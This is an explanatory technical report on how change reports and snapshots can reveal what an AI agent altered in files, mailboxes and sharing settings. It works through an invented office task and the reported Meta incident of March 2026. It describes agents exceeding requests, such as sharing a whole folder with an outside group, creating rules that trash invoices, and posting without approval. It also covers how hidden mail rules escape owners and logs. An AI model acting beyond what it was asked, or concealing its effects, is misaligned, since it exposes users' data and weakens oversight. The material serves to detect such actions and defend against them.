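The program that compares two versions of a document first has to read them, and reading tools differ in what they return. Liu and colleagues measured this for the 21 constructions that make a file's extracted text differ from what Office displays. They ran 13 extraction tools on test files and grouped the constructions into six classes:

| Class | Constructions | What happens | Example | Average share of tools that returned the content |
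|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 5 | Office displays something other than the stored value | A number format that replaces a cell's number with fixed text | 93% |
| Visibility | 3 | Office doesn't draw an object or piece of text | A text box beyond the edge of the page | 83% |
| State | 6 | The content is in a part that the current view leaves out | A hidden sheet or filtered row | 75% |
| Linearization | 2 | Turning the layout into plain text brings out extra content | A value underneath a merged cell | 50% |
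| Compatibility | 2 | The file contains alternatives for different programs, and Office picks one | The alternative that Office didn't pick | 28% |
| Scope | 3 | The content is outside the main text | An image description or a link's address | 19% |

The tools mostly agreed on Excel files, because visible and hidden cells are stored in the same part of the file. Word spreads hidden content over many places. Of the eight kinds of hidden content in Word files, the library python-docx returned only text with the "hidden" font setting. Three other tools made only for text documents each returned that and four more.

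These differences determine which changes a comparison can find. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, only two of the nine tools that read Word files returned the address behind a link. If an agent changed a link's address but kept its label, the other seven would produce the same text before and after, so a comparison would miss the change. Text-extraction tools also generally don't return data validation rules, and no file reader can find permissions that the service stores outside the file.

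Both snapshots need the same tool, version and settings. The converter pandoc missed a text box beyond the edge of the page in version 3.8.3 and returned it in version 3.10. If someone updated pandoc between the two snapshots, it would look as if the agent had added the text box. Keeping the original file for a while lets someone read it again if the tool changes.

A program that produces change reports can also detect differences that its file parser can't interpret. An Office file is an archive of separate parts, so the program can compare each part in the two versions. If the part that holds the comments is gone, the program can report that it is missing even if the parser ignores comments. This check produces many false alarms, because saving a document often rewrites parts without changing their meaning. It works best as a backup, with a message that part of the file changed in a way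 the program couldn't describe.

### When hidden content is normal

Liu and colleagues also counted each construction separately in their collection of ordinary files (2,000 Excel, 2,000 Word and 263 PowerPoint). Six of the 21 constructions didn't occur, and ten occurred in fewer than 2% of files of the relevant type. The other five occurred in between 2.75% and 16.5%: page headers in spreadsheets, hidden columns, alternative content for older programs, links with a label in place of the address, and descriptions of images.

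If 17.5% of the manager's 212 files contained at least one of the 21 constructions, as in the collection overall, a check for those constructions would flag about 37 files before the agent started. Comparing the files before and after the task would flag only those that had changed.

It is more informative to find a rare construction, such as a value underneath a merged cell or a stored result that doesn't match its formula. If nobody took a snapshot before the task, checking for these can at least identify files worth opening, but it can't show whether the agent was responsible.

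Also, only the comparison can find a change inside content that was already hidden. If an agent alters a formula in a column that was hidden before the task, the page may look the same and a check for hidden columns gives the same result as before, but the comparison shows both the old formula and the new one.

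## Mail rules, forwarding and deleted attachments

Comparing the office manager's mailbox before and after the task would show three new mail rules and an old message missing its attachment. The manager still wouldn't know which messages the rules will move to the trash or what the attachment contained. A program can estimate the rules' effect by testing them on past mail, but it can identify or restore the attachment only if it saved enough data before the attachment was removed.

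### How a mail rule works

When a message arrives, the mail service checks it against a rule's conditions and carries out the rule's actions if it matches. A Gmail filter can check the sender, recipients, subject, size, text and whether the message has an attachment, according to Google's *REST Resource* page on filters. It can also include any query that works in Gmail's search box. The filter acts only on messages that meet all of its conditions. It treats each message separately, so one reply can go to the trash while the rest of the conversation stays in the inbox.

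Outlook rules have more parts. Microsoft lists a name, conditions, exceptions, actions, a position in the order of rules, and a switch that turns the rule on or off. If *C*(*m*) means that message *m* meets the conditions and *X*(*m*) means that an exception applies to it, the rule acts when:

*C*(*m*) and not *X*(*m*)

A mail rule without conditions or exceptions acts on every message. Microsoft's *New-TransportRule* warns administrators about this for organisation-wide rules. A rule of this kind that deletes mail might delete everything the organisation sends and receives.

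Rule order matters when a message matches more than one rule. Microsoft's *Stop processing more rules in Outlook* describes a user with one rule that moves "Wedding plans" messages to a folder and another that deletes all messages with attachments. A wedding message with an attachment matches both. To keep it, the user selects "Stop processing more rules" on the wedding rule, and Outlook then ignores the later rule for that message.

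The same option lets an agent keep an old rule from running without editing it. Suppose the manager has a rule that copies invoices to an accounts folder, and an agent puts a new rule with the stop option ahead of it. An invoice that matches both rules no longer reaches the accounts folder, although the text of the old rule is unchanged. A snapshot of the rules therefore has to include their order and whether each one is on.

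Gmail filters have no name, no order and no option to stop other filters from running. The Gmail API has no command for editing a filter, so a program has to delete the old one and create another, which gets a new identifier. A comparison that matches filters by identifier then shows a deletion and an addition. If most of the conditions are the same, a change report can show the pair as one edit. Deletion is permanent, so the earlier snapshot may be the only record of what the old filter did.

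### Where to look

Settings other than rules also affect mail without changing the messages on screen. Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, holds the mail that people in many offices read in Outlook.

| Setting | Possible effect | In Gmail | In Outlook with Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail rules | Trash, move or forward matching mail | Filters | Inbox rules, sweep rules and organisation-wide mail flow rules |
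| Account-wide forwarding | Send all new mail to another address | Forwarding settings | A forwarding address on the mailbox, separate from its rules |
| Delegates | Let someone else read or send the user's mail | Delegated accounts | Delegates and folder permissions |
| Automatic replies | Answer incoming mail with a fixed text | Vacation responder | Automatic replies |
| Blocked senders | Send a person's mail to the spam or junk folder | Blocked addresses | Blocked senders in the junk mail settings |

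Sweep rules clear out mail from a particular sender, for example by keeping only the latest message, so an agent might well use one to deal with newsletters. Microsoft's command for listing inbox rules has separate options for sweep rules and hidden rules, so a snapshot program that uses only the default settings may miss both.

Automatic replies and blocked senders matter even though neither sends the user's mail to an outsider. An agent that leaves an old out-of-office message switched on gives wrong information to everyone who writes, and the user may learn of it only when someone mentions the reply. Blocking a supplier has the same effect as a rule that hides its mail. Google's filter format has no action for blocking a sender, so a program that records only filters may miss blocked addresses.

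### What a program can change in Gmail

To create filters, a program needs an additional permission, which Google describes as "See, edit, create, or change your email settings and filters in Gmail". A user who wants help with newsletters could reasonably grant it. The permission also covers filters that hide mail, though the description doesn't mention this.

Account-wide forwarding has stricter limits. According to Google's *Method* page on automatic forwarding, a program can change this setting through the Gmail API only if it uses a service account with domain-wide authority, meaning a software account that an administrator has authorised to act for users across the organisation. An assistant that one user connects to a mailbox normally has no such authority. However, the restriction doesn't apply to an agent that clicks through Gmail's settings pages in the user's browser, because it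 doesn't use the API.

According to Google's *Managing Forwarding*, Google requires verification for most outside addresses but not for addresses in the user's own domain. The owner of the address verifies it by clicking a link in a message from Google. This confirms that the recipient agrees to receive the mail, but not that the user wants to send it. Google's sample program turns on forwarding and moves the original messages to the trash, which would leave the user with an empty inbox.

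A delegate gets even more access. Google's *Manage delegates* explains that delegates can read, send and delete a user's mail, and that a user can have up to 25. Delegates must belong to the same organisation as the user. Only a program with domain-wide authority can add a delegate, and the access then takes effect without a verification email.

The same restriction makes delegates hard to check. A program needs domain-wide authority even to list them, according to Google's *Gmail API . users . settings . delegates*. In *Manage delegates on Google accounts*, a user of the automation service Make reports that an ordinary connection could read the account's automatic-reply settings, but Google rejected the request for its delegates. A snapshot program with ordinary access should therefore mark delegates as unchecked, or the office should have an administrator run the delegate check.

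### What Gmail users and administrators can find out

Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account* describes a notice that appears in the Gmail inbox for one week after someone turns on account-wide forwarding or creates a filter that forwards mail. A user who is on holiday that week may never see it. The page describes no notice for filters that trash or archive mail, such as the manager's three rules.

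Administrators' logs record the effects of mail settings better than changes to the settings themselves. Google's *Gmail Activity Events* lists 34 kinds of event, including automatic forwarding under an account's forwarding setting, moving a message to the trash, deleting it permanently and granting access to a delegate, but not creating a filter. An administrator could see that messages went to the trash without finding an entry for the filter that sent them there.

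A separate log covers account settings. Google's *User Accounts Audit Activity Events* lists only one forwarding event, which records that someone turned on forwarding to an address outside the organisation's domain and includes that address. Forwarding to a colleague inside the domain doesn't fit that description, though it can still expose confidential mail to the wrong person.

The Gmail log can help distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. According to Google's *Gmail log events*, entries can name the app or delegate that acted, and a field called "By an agent" records whether a flow or agent performed the action. The agent details aren't available for message delivery events. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) describes new entries for messages that Google's assistant Gemini reads on a user's behalf. These entries show which mail an assistant had access to, which can't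 be learned by comparing settings.

### What a program can change in Exchange

Programs can list, create, edit and delete inbox rules through Microsoft's interface. The example in Microsoft's *New-MgUserMailFolderMessageRule* creates a rule called "From partner" that forwards mail from senders whose name or address contains "adele" to a colleague and stops later rules from running on it. The rule's name does not show that it forwards mail or affects other rules.

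Administrators can also manage rules with Exchange PowerShell, a command-line tool, but creating one rule this way can remove others. Microsoft's *New-InboxRule* warns that creating, editing or removing a rule with this tool also removes outbound rules and any client-side rules that Outlook has disabled. Client-side rules run in Outlook itself, so they work only while it is running. The warning in Microsoft's *Set-InboxRule* more broadly covers all client-side rules created by Outlook. If an agent added a rule with PowerShell, its action log would contain a single successful call. Only comparing the complete lists of rules from before and after the call would show which others had disappeared.

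Microsoft's reference page for inbox rules doesn't mention any notice to the mailbox's owner when a program creates a rule. Users can find their rules in Outlook under Settings > Mail > Rules.

Exchange gives administrators a better record of rule changes than Gmail does. Its mailbox auditing is on by default and covers actions by owners, delegates and administrators. CIAOPS's guide for administrators, *Copilot audit logs in Purview*, lists changes to inbox rules and folder permissions among the actions that Exchange logs by default.

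An administrator has to search for more than one kind of log entry to find mail rules. The security company Splunk created rules in several ways and found that the entry's name depended on the method. Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* recommends watching for New-InboxRule, Set-InboxRule and UpdateInboxRules. The search should also cover the forwarding address set on the mailbox itself. A detection rule in Elastic's *M365 Exchange Inbox Forwarding Rule Created* shows that this address appears in a different field from the addresses in rules.

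### Trying new rules on past mail

A rule's effect depends on what people send, so even a complete and accurate copy of its text doesn't reliably show what it will do. In the invented office task, the three new rules trash any message with "newsletter" in the sender's address, "digest" in the subject or "unsubscribe" in the text. All three look sensible to someone who has just asked an agent to clear out newsletters, but the third also trashes one supplier's invoices, because the supplier's billing service puts an unsubscribe link at the bottom of every message. The manager can't tell that from the rule, and may never have noticed the link.

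A mail filter can also match more messages than people expect. Gmail's sender condition matches display names as well as addresses. Its recipient condition includes people who were copied in, and the part of an address before the @ sign is enough for a match. A filter for mail to "accounts" could therefore catch messages in which a supplier copied in its own accounts department.

A replay avoids having to guess. The program applies the rules to messages that have already arrived and works out what would have happened to each one, without moving anything. Let *P* be the set of past messages, *R* the rules before the task and *R′* the rules after it. If *f*(*m*, *R*) is what happens to message *m* under rules *R*, then the messages affected by the change are:

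*A* = {*m* in *P* : *f*(*m*, *R′*) ≠ *f*(*m*, *R*)}

Running both sets of rules leaves out messages that an old rule would have trashed anyway. It also finds messages that the new rules affect indirectly, by stopping an older rule from running.

The manager received 1,200 messages in the 90 days before the task. The new rules would have trashed 96 of them, or 8%, including seven supplier invoices:

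| Text that triggers the rule | Messages matched | Matched by no other new rule | Supplier invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "newsletter" in the sender's address | 40 | 26 | 0 |
| "digest" in the subject | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| "unsubscribe" in the text | 58 | 36 | 7 |
| All three rules together | 96 | | 7 |

The matches for the individual rules add up to 118 because 22 messages match two rules each. The manager could delete the "unsubscribe" rule or add an exception for the supplier's address. Either change would have kept all seven invoices out of the trash. With the rule deleted, the other two rules would still have trashed 60 messages. With the exception, the three rules would have trashed the remaining 89. If nobody changes the rules and the supplier keeps sending invoices at the same rate, about 28 will go to the trash in a year.

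The replay should use the snapshot from before the task, because the agent has since removed the newsletters from the inbox. It should include archived mail and other folders, and treat each message as if it had just arrived. For example, if a filter looks for unread mail, the replay should count messages that the manager has since read.

Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash, so a 90-day replay leaves out much of the mail that a user regularly throws away. The replay therefore underestimates how many unwanted messages a rule would catch and overstates the invoices' share of the total.

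A Gmail user can do a simple replay by hand by searching for a filter's conditions, since filters and searches use the same ones. Google's forwarding instructions suggest clicking Search to check the conditions before creating a filter. The number of results may differ from a program's count because Gmail usually groups messages into conversations. For Outlook, a program has to test the conditions itself. Looking for words in the subject or text, a condition in Microsoft's *messageRulePredicates resource type*, is straightforward. If the program can't reproduce a condition, the change report should list the rule's effect as unknown.

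The same method works for rules that forward mail, where the useful details are how many messages would have left the organisation and who sent them.

### What past mail can't predict

Ninety days of mail contain few messages that arrive once a year, such as a tax notice or an insurance renewal, and none from a supplier the office hasn't hired yet. Even if future messages came independently from the same mix, a rule that would have trashed no important mail among the 1,200 messages might still trash up to about three important ones in every 1,200. This is the 95% upper limit, found by solving (1 − *p*)^1200 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.25%. Real mail changes over time, so the risk could be higher.

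A longer period is more likely to include annual messages, but older mail may reflect current suppliers and newsletters less accurately. The program could replay a full year of mail and show the last 90 days separately.

Rules also interact with settings that the program may not have read. An organisation-wide rule can redirect a message before it reaches the mailbox, and a client-side rule runs only while Outlook is open. The replay's results also become outdated when someone adds or reorders a rule, so the program should repeat the replay after each change to the rules, including the user's own.

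After a week or two, the program can compare what the rules did with the prediction. This works if the rules move messages to the trash, where they stay for a while. If an Outlook rule deletes mail permanently, the user should know that before the rule runs.

### What account takeovers show about unnoticed rules

Criminals who break into mail accounts often create rules to hide the break-in from the owner. Intruders created the rules in the cases below, and nobody has established a link to AI agents. The cases are still useful because a rule is just as hard for the owner to notice when an agent creates it.

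*Email Collection* (2020), an entry in the catalogue of attack methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE, explains that a forwarding rule can keep sending mail to an intruder after an administrator has reset the account's password. It names five groups that have forwarded or redirected victims' mail. One of them, Scattered Spider, redirected the messages that warned users about suspicious activity in their accounts. Another, LAPSUS$, used an organisation-wide rule to send all of a company's mail to a new account. Checking each user's inbox rules wouldn't reveal such a rule.

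MITRE warns that intruders can hide an inbox rule from Outlook and most administration tools, and recommends regular audits of forwarding rules. After attacks on companies in the energy sector, Microsoft advised the companies to remove the intruders' inbox rules, because resetting passwords was not enough.

The security company Proofpoint found malicious mail rules in about 10% of the breached accounts it examined from the last quarter of 2025. The rules often had very short or meaningless names and moved messages to folders people seldom open, such as Archive or RSS Subscriptions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mailbox Rule Abuse Emerges as Stealthy Post-Compromise Threat*.

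In November 2026 the security company Reco described an intruder who took over eight accounts at one organisation and created a rule in each that hid all incoming mail by deleting or archiving it. ThreatRoundup's *A Rule Named ‘a’* (2026) summarises the report. The rules had names such as "a", "cc" and "...", had no conditions, and were set to stop later rules from running. The median time between the intruder's first sign-in and the new rule was about seven minutes, and the time in one account was 48 seconds. Reco was moderately confident that a script had carried out these steps and had low confidence that an AI agent had.

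None of the eight rules forwarded mail, so checking only for forwarding would have missed them all. Reco also looked at 501 changes to inbox rules in 46 organisations over 30 days. Only the intruder's eight rules combined a name of one to three characters, no conditions, the stop option and an action that deleted or archived mail. This combination is therefore a good warning sign of a takeover.

A search for suspicious rules would not help find the manager's three rules, which have ordinary conditions and could have names like "Newsletter clean-up". The filters that Claude Opus 4.6 created in ClawsBench also targeted particular senders. Such a search can miss an agent's well-meant mistakes, while a replay shows the effect of both these and suspicious rules. For example, a rule without conditions would match all 1,200 of the manager's messages.

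These cases are only indirect evidence that people overlook rules. Neither Reco's figures nor Proofpoint's show how long the owners took to notice the rules, and in Reco's case automated defences limited the damage. But intruders would gain little from hiding replies and security warnings with rules if most people checked them often.

### Deleted attachments

An agent clearing out a mailbox might remove large attachments to save space but keep the messages. Mail programs differ in whether they show the removal. Thunderbird keeps an entry with the attachment's name and a note that the user deleted it. Apple Mail adds a line to the message about the missing file. Classic Outlook for Windows removes the attachment without a note, so the message looks as if it never had one, unless its text mentions an attachment.

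Microsoft's interface for programs has a command that deletes one attachment from a message without adding a marker. Gmail's doesn't let a program edit a stored message, so the program has to insert a copy without the attachment and delete the original. Programs that use IMAP, a common standard for working with mail on a server, do the same. The copy contains a note about the removal only if the program adds one.

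A comparison therefore finds the same message with one attachment fewer in Exchange, whereas in Gmail it finds that one message has disappeared and another has appeared with the same sender, subject and date. The two Gmail messages usually have the same Message-ID, a code that the sender's mail program adds to identify the message. The snapshot program should match messages by this code as well as by Gmail's own identifier. Otherwise the change report will list an unexplained deletion and a new message that seems to be years old.

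Administrators' logs are of limited help here. Google lists no Gmail log event for removing an attachment, though the log may show that someone deleted the original message. The log can also record the names and hashes of attachments, but Google says administrators can search only for data in messages that haven't been deleted from the trash. Exchange logs updates to messages by default, according to CIAOPS, so the removal may appear there as an edit, but the log entry doesn't restore the file.

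What a change report can do depends on what the program stored before the task:

| Stored beforehand | Possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| Number of attachments in each message | Show that one is missing |
| Their names, types and sizes | Identify the missing file to the user |
| A hash of each attachment | Confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the same file |
| The attachment or the complete message | Restore it |

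Names and sizes take up little space, and a program can usually read them without downloading the attachments. To calculate hashes, it has to download each file once. If the manager's old mail contains 5,000 attachments averaging 400 kilobytes, full copies take up about 2 gigabytes.

The agent's harness can use fewer resources by saving the complete message just before any call that would edit or delete it. This protects only against calls that the harness recognises, so the program still needs attachment names and sizes for the whole mailbox to detect other losses. If the mailbox is on legal hold, Exchange keeps the earlier version of an edited message, which may offer another way to recover the attachment.

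Saving the complete message is better than saving the attachment alone, because the user can then recover exactly what the sender sent. Putting the attachment back into the stripped message may not recreate the original, and a digital signature on the message may no longer be valid.

The comparison should treat pictures in the text separately from attached files. Many mail programs store the logo in a signature as an attachment, and a report that listed missing logos as prominently as missing contracts would make the important losses hard to find.

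Some attachments are only links to files in OneDrive or Google Drive. The message contains no copy of the file, so a full backup of the mailbox can't restore it. The recipient loses the file if someone deletes it or withdraws access, even though the message hasn't changed.

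## Sharing settings and who gained or lost access

The office manager asked the agent to give one person access to one file. The agent instead shared the whole folder with the auditor's firm, which added one entry to the folder's sharing list and let 14 people open 212 files. A change report that lists only the new entry is accurate, but to work out who can now open which files, the manager would still have to know what the folder contains, who belongs to the firm's group and how the file service applies a folder's sharing settings to a group.

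### What a sharing setting contains

A file's sharing setting consists of permissions, each of which gives somebody a role. The table below draws on Google's sharing instructions, Debian's copy of Google's reference for programmers (*drive_v3.permissions.html*), and Microsoft's *Permission resource type*.

| Part | Google Drive | OneDrive and SharePoint |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | A person, a group, everyone in an organisation, or anyone | People or groups by invitation, or whoever a link covers |
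| Role | Viewer, Commenter, Editor or Owner, with further roles in shared drives | Read, write or owner |
| Inheritance | A folder's permissions apply to its contents unless limited access blocks them | An item can inherit permissions from a folder above it |
| Expiry | For people and groups only, at most a year ahead | An optional date, which can also apply to a link |
| Sharing onward | Editors can share by default | No separate field in the permission |

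A snapshot program can easily lose or misread some of these details. Google's interface returns only a few fields by default, so the program has to request others, including expiry. Microsoft can record "no expiry" as a date in the year 1, so a display that copied that date would make the access appear to have expired.

Editors added by the agent can give more people access after the agent has finished. An owner can stop editors from sharing a particular file, but Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing* explains that anyone who can edit the folder containing it can still share that folder. People added to the folder then get the file too. If the agent made the auditor's group an Editor of the manager's folder, any of the 14 members could by default invite others. Viewers can't share a file, but they can download it unless the owner has turned that off.

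Drive normally emails people when someone shares a file with them, but a program can turn that email off unless it is transferring ownership. If the email is sent, the auditor's colleagues might hear about the folder before the manager does.

### Why a list of entries misleads

Comparing the permission entries before and after a task is an obvious check, but entries and access can change separately.

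Some new or altered sharing entries don't change who has access. Google recently moved old files with restricted access to its newer limited-access setting. The University of Michigan's *Migration update for legacy restricted access files in Google Drive* explains that the same people can still open the files, but each file now has a restricted symbol and a note in its activity record. A comparison of settings from before and after the move would list every converted file. In OneDrive and SharePoint, an agent can create a link that works only for people who already have access, which adds an entry without giving anyone new access.

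The record of an invitation can also change without any change in sharing. If the recipient has no matching account, Microsoft may add the account details only when that person first signs in. A program that compares the raw records could wrongly report this as a new grant of access.

Access can also change without a sharing command. An agent that moves a private file into a shared folder gives the folder's users access to the file, but the agent's action log shows only a move. Someone who joins a group gains access to everything the group can open, but the permission entries on those files don't change.

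Removing an entry doesn't always remove access. Drive's sharing window can list people under "Access removed", but Google warns that someone on that list can still open the file through a group or the file's general access setting. An administrator's policy can also block access that an entry seems to grant. According to Google's *Drive log events*, the log labels a file "Shared externally" when someone shares it with a group that allows outside members. The label appears even if the group has no outside members, or if the organisation has turned off external sharing and outside members can't open the file.

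Inheritance makes a raw comparison long as well as misleading. If the manager's folder has no subfolders, a program that checks each item finds the auditor's group on the folder and on each of the 212 files, so one grant produces 213 new entries. Google's interface identifies the source of an inherited entry in shared drives, but in My Drive it shows only that the entry is inherited. OneDrive for Business and SharePoint don't return the source either. When the source is missing, the program has to compare each file's entries with those of the folders above it to group them under one cause.

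### Comparing effective access

Effective access is who can open or edit an item once groups, links and inherited permissions count. Let *H*(*s*) be the set of all combinations of person, file and ability that hold in state *s*, where the abilities are viewing, commenting, editing and sharing. The comparison consists of two lists:

- gained: *H*(*s′*) ∖ *H*(*s*)
- lost: *H*(*s*) ∖ *H*(*s′*)

The comparison includes what each person can do with a file so that it shows changes in role. If an agent turns a viewer into an editor, a comparison of only people and files would show no change, because that person could already open the file.

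To work out *H*(*s*) for a file in Drive, a program can do the following:

1. Collect the permissions on the file and on the folders above it, going no higher than the nearest folder with limited access.
2. Replace each group with its members.
3. Leave out permissions that have expired.
4. Combine everything that applies to each person. Someone who can view a folder and edit one file in it can edit that file.

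In the invented office task, the auditor belongs to the group, and none of its 14 members could open any of the files before. Counting only the ability to view, the group gained 14 × 212 = 2,968 pairs of person and file:

| Who gained access | To what | Pairs | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor | The budget workbook | 1 | Yes |
| The auditor | The other 211 files | 211 | No |
| 13 colleagues | The budget workbook | 13 | No |
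| 13 colleagues | The other 211 files | 2,743 | No |
| Total | | 2,968 | 1 |

The agent made two mistakes, and their effects multiplied. Sharing the folder with the auditor alone would have produced 212 pairs, and sharing the workbook with the whole group would have produced 14. The breakdown also helps the manager correct the problem. Removing the group from the folder would also cut off the auditor, so the manager has to share the workbook with the auditor directly.

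The result depends on who already had access. Suppose one of the 13 colleagues could already view 12 of the files from last year's audit. The group's new entry would be identical, but the number of pairs gained would fall to 2,956. If the agent then deleted the colleague's 12 old permissions as duplicates, a list of entries would show 12 removals, but the comparison of effective access would correctly show that nobody lost view access.

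The number of pairs measures how widely the agent shared the files, not how much harm it did. One payroll file shared with the wrong person may matter more than 2,000 pairs involving old meeting agendas, so the report needs to name the files as well as give the total.

Removing an expiry date changes nobody's access on the day of the task, so the program should also calculate both sets for a later date. Drive's expiry dates can't be more than a year ahead, so calculating the sets for a date just over a year away distinguishes temporary access from permanent access.

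The calculation depends on the program's model of the service's rules, which are not always clear. Google's help page on limiting sharing describes setting a file to "Restricted" as overriding the folder's permissions, but later states that files in a shared folder always inherit them. Google also tells programmers that permission entries don't ultimately determine what a user can do. Drive has separate "capabilities" fields for that, but they describe only the current user, so a program signed in as the manager can't use them to learn what the auditor's colleagues can open. To help check this, the office can add a test account from outside the organisation to a trial folder in the same way and see which files it can open.

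Drive doesn't support simultaneous permission changes to the same file and applies only the last one. An agent that adds two people at once may therefore log two calls even though only one person gains access.

### When nobody can count the people

The comparison needs a list of people, which some permissions don't have. In those cases, a change report should state what the program could determine and mark the rest as unknown.

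| Permission | What the program can establish | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| A link open to anyone | The files, the role and any expiry date | "Anyone with the link can view these 212 files without signing in. We can't tell how many people have it." |
| A group whose membership changes | The members today | "14 people can view these 212 files today. Anyone who joins the group later can view them too." |
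| A group the user can't list | The group's name and address | "Everyone in this group can view these 212 files. We couldn't check who belongs to it." |

An open link can reach more people whenever someone forwards it, but the program can still include it in the comparison as a special member of the set called "anyone with the link". The program should not assume that a person already had access just because such a link existed, since that person may never have received it. If an agent adds the auditor's group to files that already had an open link, the report should list the group as having gained access.

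The word "link" alone is too vague for a report. Microsoft's interface also has links for specific people, and it returns their names, so the program can count them like any other recipients. Drive distinguishes files that anyone with the link can open from public files that people can find through a search. Publishing a Google document to the web is a separate setting, and the user has to stop publishing the document to take it down. A report that covered only the sharing list could miss a published copy.

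Any count for a group needs a date because the group's membership can change. If two people join the auditor's group next month, the count rises by 424 pairs without any action by the agent or the manager. The auditor's firm decides who joins, so the manager can prevent this only by removing the group. Google Chat spaces work the same way. Google explains that when a user grants a space access to a file, people who join the space later also get access, and people who leave lose it unless they have access in another way. The program could repeat the comparison every month for groups that an agent has added, and the report could show newcomers separately.

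In the manager's case, the group may well belong to another company, so the office couldn't list its members. Drive's permission record gives a group's name and email address, but not who its members are or how many there are. The figure of 14 would then have to come from the auditor. Until it does, the report can give only a minimum: the auditor and everyone else in the group can open 212 files. Entering the group as one person would also give 212, but would present it as the total.

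### People who lost access

When an agent removes someone's access to a file, that person usually finds out when it won't open, perhaps weeks later. In one ClawsBench case, an agent removed public access to a draft blog post that had been shared publicly on purpose.

A recent change to Google Drive makes it easier to remove more access than intended. Until September 2025, a user who restricted access to one item in a shared folder could choose "update item only". Google's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025) announced the end of that option. Now, removing someone from a file also removes them from the file's entire folder if they have access to that folder. If the manager asks an agent to take a former bookkeeper off the budget workbook, and the bookkeeper has access through the folder, the result is 212 lost pairs instead of one.

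An agent that uses Drive's programming interface may get a different result from the same request. Google warns that programs may still be creating exceptions for single files in My Drive, and it lets developers opt in to the new rules early. Under those rules, trying to remove inherited access from a single file produces an error. Depending on how the agent works, the bookkeeper could lose access to the whole folder, lose access to only the workbook, or keep access to everything. A reader can tell which of these happened from the comparison, but not from the agent's description of the request.

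Transferring a file's ownership can also cause people to lose access. The previous owner becomes an editor, and an optional setting moves the file out of its previous folders and into the new owner's main folder. Anyone who could open the file only through one of those previous folders then loses access.

Switching on limited access for a folder removes everyone who had access only through the folder above, though they may still see the folder's name in grey. Switching it off lets everyone with access to the folder above back in. Drive applied limited access to some files automatically, and once somebody turns it off for one of those files, nobody can turn it back on. To limit access again, the user has to put the file in a new folder with limited access. A report should warn the user about this, because an "undo" button that only restored the old setting wouldn't work.

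The list of people who lost access should name each person where possible, along with the files and the action responsible. If the agent closed an open link, the people who relied on it can't be named, so the report should list them as an unknown number. Removals that the user asked for also need checking. If the user asked to remove the bookkeeper's access to a workbook, but the bookkeeper belongs to an accounts group that can still open it, the report should list the bookkeeper as still having access through that group.

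### What users and administrators can see

An ordinary Drive user can see who owns a file and who has access to it in the Details panel. The Activity panel shows when someone shared or unshared an item, according to Google's *Check activity & file versions*. The manager could find the shared folder there, but would still have to work out which people can open which files.

Administrators get more detail from the Drive log. Google lists fields for the user whose access changed, the file's previous and new visibility, and the app that performed the action. An "Impersonation" field shows whether an app used organisation-wide authority to act for a user. These fields can help administrators distinguish an agent's sharing from the manager's own. The search covers the last seven days by default. Google logs most events only for files whose owners have a supported edition.

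After a mistake, an administrator may also be able to use the log to see which of the auditor's colleagues opened the manager's files. The log normally shows outsiders as anonymous, but it identifies them when they view or edit a document that someone explicitly shared with them or their group. For an open link, it records views and downloads by people who aren't signed in, but not their names. The auditor's firm has no matching record that access was granted, because Google logs this kind of sharing only for the organisation that owns the file.

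In OneDrive and SharePoint, users can see who has access now in the sharing panel, while the audit log is a tool for administrators. A program can read current permissions for the user, but the fields Microsoft lists include an expiry date and no creation date, so a single reading can't show which permissions are new.

### Whether people understand permission displays

Drive users still have to combine several lists themselves to see everyone who can open a file. Google advises always checking both "People with access" and "General access".

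Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents could share files. Reeder, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) argued in *Expandable Grids for Visualizing and Authoring Computer Security Policies* that a list of interacting rules is hard to understand because users have to work out the combined effect themselves. They built a grid of people and files that shows the resulting access, and compared it with the Windows XP permission window. The 36 participants did far better with the grid on a broad range of tasks.

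The study's results support showing effective access instead of individual permission entries, though the evidence is indirect. The participants read and set permissions because the researchers asked them to, while a manager who believes the task went well has less reason to study a grid of permissions. Windows XP's permission rules also differ from those of current online services.

A complete grid would be too large for the manager to read. The auditor's group alone would fill 2,968 cells, nearly all with the same content. One row for the group and one column for the folder would show the group's access in a single cell, which the manager could expand to see names and files. The grid should distinguish this change from access that existed before, since current permissions alone don't show what the agent changed.

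### The Meta incident of March 2026

An agent can also contribute to a change in access without changing any permissions itself. In March 2026, Jyoti Mann of the technology news site The Information reported on a major security alert at Meta. A software engineer had used an in-house AI agent to analyse another employee's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

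An employee then followed the incorrect advice. For nearly two hours, unauthorised staff could access systems containing sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

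An employee made the change that exposed the data. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had done nothing technical beyond posting inaccurate advice, and that further checks by the employee would have prevented the exposure (quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, 2026). Meta has an interest in that account, but the news reports agree that an employee acted on the advice. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* adds that other security issues reportedly made the incident more severe.

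The agent's unrequested action was the forum post, which everyone on the forum could see. A complete log of its actions would contain that post and no change to anyone's access. Comparing snapshots of effective access could have revealed the exposure, but only if they covered the systems the employee changed. A second snapshot taken after the repair would have missed it, as with any short-lived sharing. A check for outside recipients would have found nothing, because the people who gained access worked at Meta. A change report that caught the exposure should have identified the employee as the person who made the change and listed the agent's post separately as the advice the employee followed.

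## Hidden sheets, hidden rows and data validation in spreadsheets

The agent made a hidden sheet visible in the office manager's budget workbook and removed the data validation from a status column. Removing the validation changes nothing on the screen, but it can lead to a wrong total weeks later.

### What a workbook can keep out of sight

The workbook, styles and sheet parts of an Excel file can each contain settings that keep something out of sight:

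| Item | Where the file stores it | How a user can find it | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sheet | A state value in the workbook part | Right-click a sheet tab and choose Unhide | Reveal or conceal a whole sheet |
| "Very hidden" sheet | Another value of the same setting | Use a program or Excel's macro editor | Keep the sheet off the Unhide list too |
| Hidden row or column | A mark on the row or column in the sheet's part | Look for a gap in the row numbers or column letters | Alter what people read, print and chart |
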